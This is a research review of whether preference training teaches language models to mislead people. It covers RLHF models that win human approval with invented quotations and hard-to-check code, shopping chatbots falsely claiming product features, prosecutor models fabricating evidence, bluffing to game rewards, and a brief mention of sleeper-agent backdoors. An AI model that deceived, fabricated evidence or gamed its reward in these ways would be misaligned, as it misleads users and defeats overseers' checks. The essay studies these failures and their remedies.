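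Reward models can also favour features that their raters do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that four reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Training against such a model could produce errors that the reward model scores highly but that do not fool people, so a developer has to measure the false positive rate with human raters.

Readers cannot rely on a model's wording to warn them of errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The models were wrong in 64.0% of hedged answers, but also in 40.2% of unhedged ones. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show whether that training removed the hedges.

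### Three causes of a convincing error

Longer answers can raise the rater false positive rate, as can errors that the model does not detect. A rise alone therefore does not show that training selected errors for their persuasiveness.

If training favoured errors because they persuade, the candidate's wrong answers should fool more raters than the current model's do, even when the answers are equally long and contain the same number of claims. The increase should also be largest on questions that raters find hard to check.

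Longer answers can hide errors without any single claim becoming more convincing. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, and a rater has time to check three claims. In an answer with three claims, the rater finds every error. An answer with twelve claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one false claim, and the rater will find no errors in about 69% of the answers that do. The false positive rate therefore rises from zero to 69%, although factual precision is still 95%. Raters may also reward the extra length. Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature they measured, and that people saw longer answers as more factual and informative.

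A model may also state an error confidently because it assigns the wrong answer a high probability. It might have learned a common misconception from its training text. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) describe models giving wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* reports such errors across several models, including larger ones and ones trained to follow instructions. Training a model to report its uncertainty would do little for these errors, since its measured certainty is already high. If the model made the same mistakes with the same certainty before preference training, that training did not create them.

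None of these causes requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues call a policy "deceptive" if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever the cause. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth rather than dishonest, because raters reward answers that sound knowledgeable. His argument is philosophical and supported by examples, not experiments. A developer who tests only for signs of a hidden motive could therefore miss all three kinds of error.

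### When the argument fails

If raters can check every answer, the selection argument no longer applies. In the 100-answer example, raters would reject all 40 wrong answers, and the policy could win more approval only by getting more questions right.

Experience with a model does not teach raters when to distrust it unless they also learn the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. Raters who never learn which answers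 were wrong are in the same position as the people without feedback.

The argument is also weaker when being right is the easier way to earn reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The model graded its own work, and its reward rose with the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the correct answers.

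Rentschler and Roberts then kept training the model for much longer. Its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and its solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This probably happened because solving the problems was at first the easiest way to get a "Yes", but once the model could solve most of them, persuasion offered more room for improvement. Giving the grader the correct answer on just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, while averaging the verdicts of four different models did not. Because the grader was a language model, the result shows how such a switch can happen but not how soon human raters would be fooled.

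*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a wrong reward score can help by keeping training from stalling on mediocre answers. A developer therefore cannot predict how a reward model will affect accuracy just by counting its mistakes.

Results from ordinary preference data are also mixed. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models with DPO. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose in five of them, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It fell in the other two, which had started with by far the highest rates, both over 42%.

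The researchers then swapped the labels on pairs where the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was true, and gave extra weight to pairs that differed in truth. All seven models made fewer errors than with standard DPO, and six made fewer than the released versions used as starting points. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the training answers as true or false and graded the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4o-mini rather than greater accuracy.

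## Does ordinary preference training teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known direct test of this question and presented it at ICLR 2025. They trained models with RLHF in three settings and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. People approved more of the answers from after training, although hardly any more of them were correct, and they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. Other researchers then reran one of the settings and found that the training code had cut out the text needed to answer most of the questions.

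### The tasks and the rewards

For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong answer to each question, so a model that guesses is right half the time. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

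The researchers started with small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, each fine-tuned on example answers. They then trained these models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, against three proxy rewards.

In one reading run, the reward model learned from about 8,500 judgments by people who had no time limit, on answers to QuALITY questions that came with supporting arguments. In the other, it learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Only the Chatbot Arena run used the general preference data that developers normally use for chat models.

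The programming run had no reward model, because there were too few human verdicts on programs to train one. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, so Wen and colleagues rewarded each program for passing its two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with the evaluators' later verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49.

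### The people who judged the answers

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers, and ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, including some who accepted any argument the model produced.

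Reading evaluators had only three minutes with the whole passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which model had produced an answer. Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was right from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

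The results come from 250 questions in each dataset.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rater false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first reading run, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. Even before RLHF, more than 40% of their verdicts on reading answers were wrong, so three minutes was too short to check either model's answers reliably.

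The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading runs and for 90% in the programming run, so the result did not come from a few gullible evaluators. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators. If training had made no difference, a change as large as the one observed would have had about a 5% chance of appearing in programming, compared with 0.3% in each reading run. Less effort does not explain the result either, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540).

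### Why count only the questions that both models got wrong?

The false positive rates in the table cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained model answered wrongly. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if wrong answers were no more convincing than before. If RLHF taught the model to get the easy questions right, its remaining errors would all be on hard questions, where raters miss more errors.

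On the reading task, the restriction also held the answer constant, because each question had only one wrong choice. When both models were wrong, they had argued for the same choice and differed only in how they argued.

It also makes the sample smaller. The researchers drew 200 questions on which the two models were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 on which they differed. For approval and overall error, they reweighted the verdicts to match how common each case was. Each false positive rate therefore comes from roughly 100 questions. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on a difference between two such rates is about 13 points either way. Rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

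As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and people's false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. On the reading task, the model learned to pick better answers without learning to argue for them, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This suggests that much of the large rise in the false positive rate came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning alone.

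### What the convincing errors looked like

Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals could do, and both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model offered a general argument, while the trained model supplied made-up quotations, with named economists and gains of billions of dollars a year. The figures were about whole national economies, so they would not have supported the answer even if the quotations had been real. An evaluator wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

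In other cases the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice. It also defended the same choice throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched to defending the other choice partway through, which revealed the error.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. This happened even when the trained model's program was further from correct. In one example, it passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the starting model's error. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions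 and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests.

The researchers selected these examples, so the examples show how people were fooled but not how often each tactic worked. The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

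### The story that the reward model never received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) originally meant to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the Chatbot Arena reading setting with the published code and, as in the original, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time in their tests.

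They found two causes in the code. During training, the reward model received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check a quotation or tell which choice the story supported. The policy received only the opening of the story, because the code limited the prompt to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable. These classifications are reasonable evidence, since GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the same questions correctly from the full stories.

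A policy in this position can do little more than guess. A reward model without access to the story gives right and wrong guesses about the same average score, so the policy can raise its reward by arguing better but not by choosing better answers. An invented quotation scores as well as a real one. By the critics' reading of the original results, accuracy in this setting went from about 52% to about 50%, both at chance level.

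Chandna and colleagues' objection that the paper never mentions these choices is slightly too strong. An appendix table lists what each model received, and the entries for the policy and the task-specific reward model do not include the passage. But the paper does not discuss the omission, and a reader could easily assume the table was abbreviated.

### What happened when the critics restored it

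The critics then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. The full stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full stories.

| Run | Model and prompts | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
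| Original setup | Old | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| All changes | New | Full for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Stories removed again | New | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | Stayed close to chance |

An appendix gives a slightly different rise for the run with all the changes, from 36% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 36% probably includes responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

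Comparing the last two runs shows that the full stories made most of the difference to accuracy. The runs do not show whether the policy or the reward model needed the stories more, because the critics gave them to both or to neither. This matters for the remedy because a policy with the full story could still learn to argue persuasively for either choice if the reward model lacked it.

The third run also weakens the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell. With the new model and prompts, accuracy no longer fell even when the information was missing. Something else they had changed must have stopped the decline, but they did not test whether it was the model or the prompts.

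The new prompts describe a fact-checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to rely on unverified ones. This change could matter a good deal because invented quotations were among the trained model's most effective tactics in the original study. A reward model that can recognize them removes much of the reward for producing them.

The critics ran no human study, so their results cover only accuracy. In the run with full stories, 28% of answers were still wrong, and people might have found those errors more convincing than before. In the run without full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, which is compatible with the original claim that models can become more persuasive without becoming more correct.

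Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. The other reading setting has the same flaw, because its reward model was also trained and used without the story. They see no reason why it would be unaffected, but they lacked the computing resources to test it.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from running the program, so the missing text didn't stop it from measuring what it was meant to measure. In the December 2025 version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming effect. This setting is limited as evidence about preference training, though, because it used no preferences. It shows that people who check programs with a few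 simple tests are easier to fool when the model was trained to pass such tests.

### The reply

That version of the critique also includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say they built flaws into the rewards on purpose, to study how flawed supervision affects a model. They did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or reward deception directly, and they argue that using an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional. They left out the story to imitate a judge who has no time to read a long document. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still depend on them.

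The reward model is only partly comparable to a hurried human judge. The evaluators in this experiment could not read the whole story in three minutes, but they had it on screen and could search it for a quotation, while the reward model had no story text to search. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had followed earlier experiments in which human judges also lacked the full story. In the version of their critique on ICLR's 2026 blog track, the critics reply that those judges had other help, including a tool for checking quotations and, in some experiments, a debate between two models.

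The comparison also does not justify shortening the story given to the policy. Hurried judging is a flaw in supervision, but a model that never receives the relevant text will be wrong about half the time even under perfect supervision. Wen and colleagues defend the shortening only by saying that it happens in practice. They do accept that people can reasonably disagree about the line between unintended and intended deception.

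### A reward for belief alone

More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) deliberately left accuracy out of the reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

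Training increased how far the 4-billion-parameter model shifted the belief of a juror who started at 10%, from an average of 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues tested them on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

When the researchers asked a model to tell invented claims from real evidence, it recognized inventions from late in training more easily than those from the start. Training against this juror therefore produced more false claims but not subtler ones, whereas the errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder for people to catch. A language model that accepts crude inventions does not reward a policy for refining them, so results with simulated listeners may be a poor guide to how people would react.

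The prosecutors also got worse at recognizing fabricated claims during training, so some of their false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. Yet teaching them to recognize false claims almost perfectly barely reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalizing those tactics in the reward cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less. The same model identified the tactics for the penalty, measured the reduction, and played the juror, so some of the reduction may reflect tactics it missed.

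Here persuasion was the assigned task, so the experiment is closest to preference training on questions whose answers raters cannot check.

### What the evidence supports

People accepted more of the trained models' errors on the same questions, and the critics do not dispute this. They question whether the training was ordinary. Their objection is strong for the one setting that used general preference data, where accuracy rose by 23 points after they restored the stories, although they changed other things too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that if a reward model lacks the evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, training can make a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate. The theory of partly informed raters predicts this risk, and here it appeared with human evaluators.

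The condition could arise in commercial systems. A developer might train a model to answer questions about long contracts using a reward model that accepts only the first few pages, or reward answers from web searches without giving the reward model the pages the policy found. Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics measured how often this happens, so we can't infer from their work how common the effect is in released models.

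A developer can look for the condition without running a human study. The first step is to count how many training prompts the software shortens and check whether the questions can still be answered from what remains. If a policy almost always picks the same letter, or its accuracy stays at chance while its reward climbs, information is probably missing. The developer can also score the same answers with and without the source document. If a false quotation scores as well as a real one in both cases, the reward model is not using the document, even if it receives all of it.

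## Where else has reward or approval risen while truthfulness fell?

People usually ask a shop's chatbot about a product because they don't know the answer, so they can rarely tell from the conversation alone whether the reply was true. A rating they give straight afterwards has the same weakness as a reward model that never received the story. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such ratings.

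### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong product

Each scenario has three products of the same kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the specifications, although some omit a feature. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which products meet it. The shopper then buys one product or none.

Liang and colleagues call the shopper's actual outcome *true utility*. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who pays $1,600 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000 scores 0.625.

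During training, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper instead of a person and picked the better of two conversations. The researchers fitted a reward model to 10,000 of these choices and trained the chatbot, Llama 2 7B, against it with PPO. The average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the scenarios must have ended in one. In one example after training, the chatbot told the shopper that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, when none did.

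DPO, which skips the reward model, ended with a rating of 0.95 and a true utility of −0.51. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to recommend restaurants and online courses.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose fixing this by asking for the rating later. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater learns whether the product met the requirement before judging the advice. The chatbot therefore gains much less by promising a resolution the television doesn't have, even though the promise can still raise the shopper's hopes.

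With this change, PPO produced a lower rating (0.41) but a positive true utility (0.18). True utility was still 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not need a large model.

Some advice has consequences that take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see the first N steps of what follows, the resulting comparison of two policies differs from the true one by at most

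γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 9 when N is zero, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, and about 1.1 when N is 20. This assumes that the rater sees what really happens. A simulator would have to predict the effects of career or medical advice over years, which is much harder than looking up a television's resolution.

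The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, with 100 people using each. Both versions were trained with DPO on the simulated shopper's ratings, one on ratings given before the outcome and the other on ratings given after it.

| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before they knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
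| People's rating once they knew it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate reliably with true utility, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have missed the problem.

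The human study shows that the timing of the feedback mattered, but it does not show that ordinary preference training made the advice worse for people, because it did not include the model from before that training. It also used only ten scenarios with replies written in advance, so its 200 participants provide less independent evidence than a sample of that size normally would.

The shopping setting exaggerates a problem that ordinary assistants also have, because the shoppers could not look anything up and almost every conversation depended on one hidden fact. The damage was smaller outside that setting. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up content, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% for question answering but only from 58% to 57% for dialogue.

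### Did the model lose track of the facts?

A chatbot might make false claims because training has damaged its ability to read a specification, or taught it to make the claim whatever the specification contains. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this with the models from the shopping experiment. They made 1,200 scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, 1,200 in which it lacked the feature, and 1,200 with no information about the feature. The table below shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

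| Specification | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model told a shopper that a product had a feature, the product's specification supported the claim about 73% of the time before training and about 39% of the time after.

To compare claims with beliefs, the researchers created a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without regard for truth. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then recorded whether the model asserted the statement when talking to the user. The index is

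Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (m₁ − m₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. This r is the ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that sincerely states false beliefs can have an index near zero, because its claims match its beliefs. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes can also have an index near zero, although its r is negative. The index measures indifference to the truth, so a developer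 still needs a separate measure of accuracy.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's claims increased most for statements it gave a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that its beliefs changed less than its claims. It could still pick the right answer in a multiple-choice question but had become less likely to tell the shopper. Multiple-choice probabilities measure belief only roughly, but the prompt often contained the relevant fact, so many of the false claims were probably not due to ignorance.

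Some misleading answers contained no false claim, so measuring factual precision would not detect them. For example, an investment adviser might truthfully mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk, a tactic called *paltering*. After accounting for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a drop in the shopper's true utility of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it.

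An LLM judge identified these tactics, and people who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The four kinds of misleading language rose by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios, but by only about 4% to 10% on two broader sets of questions.

### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, measured real people's reactions on a much larger scale. Their three experiments covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

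The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used best-of-n sampling to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 drafts.

Using a reward model to choose replies from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, moved opinions 2.32 points beyond a starting effect of 7.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models draft more similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

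The effect was different when the researchers fine-tuned the two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, and persuasion did not reliably change.

Accuracy fell much further between two released versions of GPT-4o than with the reward model. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to training that OpenAI did after building the underlying model. They could not observe that training, so the comparison cannot show whether a preference reward, a change in the training data or something else was responsible.

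### Do falsehoods persuade, or just accompany persuasion?

The results suggest that the most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by making more claims, and that the claims became less accurate as a side effect, not because falsehoods work better than facts.

When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to roughly ten. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

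Hackenburg and colleagues also told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points and lowered persuasion by 0.73 points, though the drop in persuasion could easily be due to chance. Across all the data, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

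The fabrication test is limited because the instruction produced so few extra falsehoods. It makes a large benefit from lying unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The comparisons across instructions are stronger evidence that the volume of information matters, although a model that makes more claims may also differ in other ways.

These experiments measured opinion change, not whether people accepted particular false claims, so they cannot show a rise in the rater false positive rate. The models also had instructions to win an argument, which most people do not give a chat assistant. The accuracy figures depend on ratings from GPT-4o with web search, which correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

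### When the listener rewards invention

The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests the opposite about whether invention helps. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor was explicitly instructed to be honest about what it presented.

The prosecutor invented evidence more often when the juror was harder to convince. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor did so in 73% of games after training against a juror who began with a 50% belief in guilt, and in nearly all games after training against one who began at 10%.

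Wei and colleagues then looked for tactics associated with a more convinced juror in 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, model and instructions. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive associations. Logical argument also had a positive association, so honest tactics could earn reward too, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

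People in the political experiments did not clearly reward extra fabrication, but this juror apparently did. One reason may be that the juror was a language model that could not see the prosecutor's list of evidence. If a developer replaces human raters with a model like this, training may encourage falsehoods that people would hardly reward.

Before reinforcement learning, a list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced forbidden tactics per game by 6% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding fine-tuning on honest examples brought the total reduction to between 16% and 45%. Most of this benefit faded as the models trained on the juror's belief. In some cases, a model identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its argument anyway.

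Penalties had a more lasting effect because they changed the reward itself. They worked mainly against coercion, such as threats or demands that the juror adopt a belief. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. A developer who saw the total number of forbidden tactics fall could therefore overestimate how truthful the model had become.

### Errors from training on checked answers

If a new model makes more false statements, a preference reward is not necessarily the cause. The same training run often includes problems with checkable answers, and Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding only a correct final answer can also make a model state more falsehoods. They compared models' scores before and after developers trained them to reason at length, with higher scores meaning fewer hallucinations.

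| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1, the reasoning model | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its counterpart on all three tests, but OpenAI's did better. The models in each comparison are released products that differ in more than one way, so neither comparison isolates the effect of checked rewards.

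The results for the study's smaller models are even harder to interpret. Several were *distilled*, which means they were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. One of them scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where a model chooses between two answers and guessing should score about 50%. A score that low suggests the model often failed to give a usable reply, which is a different problem from getting facts wrong.

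Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons for the harm. First, when correct answers are rare, most attempts receive no reward and the occasional success causes a large, erratic update. If a share p of answers is correct, the variance of the update divided by the square of its average is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when half the answers are correct and 99 when one in a hundred is. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and some of these will be false. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training never pushes it towards the right one.

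The last argument explains why an existing error might survive but not why training would add new ones. A simpler incentive could explain new errors. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

Li and Ng's remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. An automatic checker compares each sentence with reference texts and scores it 1 if the texts support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. With this extra reward, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on grade-school mathematics. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that penalizing unsupported steps reduced hallucinations without reducing correct answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that reasoning models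 hallucinate more, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether this holds for models that have been through a developer's full training process.

### When bluffing pays

Newer experiments isolate the incentive more cleanly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that must decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can test that input. If it answers "correct", no finite set of tests can fully confirm the answer. Rewarding "correct" without proof therefore also rewards that answer when the program has a bug.

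Let b be the payment for an unproven "correct", r the payment for a valid failing input, and p the chance that the model's attempt to find one succeeds. On a buggy program, bluffing always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should favour honesty when

pr / b > 1

One of the programming models began with p at 0.735. If both answers receive the same reward, the ratio is 0.735 and training favours the bluff, even though almost three in four honest attempts would succeed. To make honesty the better choice, the developer would have to reward a valid failing input at least 1.36 times as much as the bluff.

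Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, programs and grade-school mathematics. No model that started with a ratio above 1 ended up mostly bluffing. Models that started well below 1 collapsed into bluffing, but some that started just below 1 recovered because they got better at honest attempts before giving them up. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four models and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four models collapsed in a control condition that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that getting better at them earned no extra reward.

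The rule leaves out programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it also makes the model more likely to give that answer for buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a stricter condition:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the current success rate, with more weight on problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from correct programs. This pull weakens as the model settles on those programs, which explains why honesty can dip early in a run and then recover. Rewarding "buggy" far more causes the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. At a ratio of 3, two programming models accepted only 45% and 52% of them.

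After the model's honesty fell sharply on the easier logic puzzles, a simple probe of its internal activations could still read the right answer. As in the shopping experiment, the model had learned to make a claim that earned reward without losing the underlying information. However, the models were small, and the researchers deliberately chose a reward that favored bluffing. On the programming task, they had hidden tests that could have checked the answer "correct" but did not use them in the reward.

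### More accurate, with errors that are harder to spot

Even when a reward correctly identifies every wrong answer, a larger proportion of the errors that remain after training may be convincing. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained models to answer questions about images and rewarded only correct answers. They had first asked volunteers to check claims about the images, with five people per claim and a 20-second limit. They called a false claim obvious if at least four people judged it correctly, and elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took over 12 seconds.

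After training, the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. Its error rate fell from 46.6% to 19.4% on questions about obvious falsehoods and from 67.3% to 43.2% on questions about elusive ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, elusive cases would make up 59% of the errors before training and 69% afterwards. The model would make fewer errors of both kinds, but people would probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

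Here, the change in the mix of questions is enough to make the average error harder to spot. This differs from the shopping experiment, where the advice itself got worse, and from Wen and colleagues' result on questions that both of their models got wrong.

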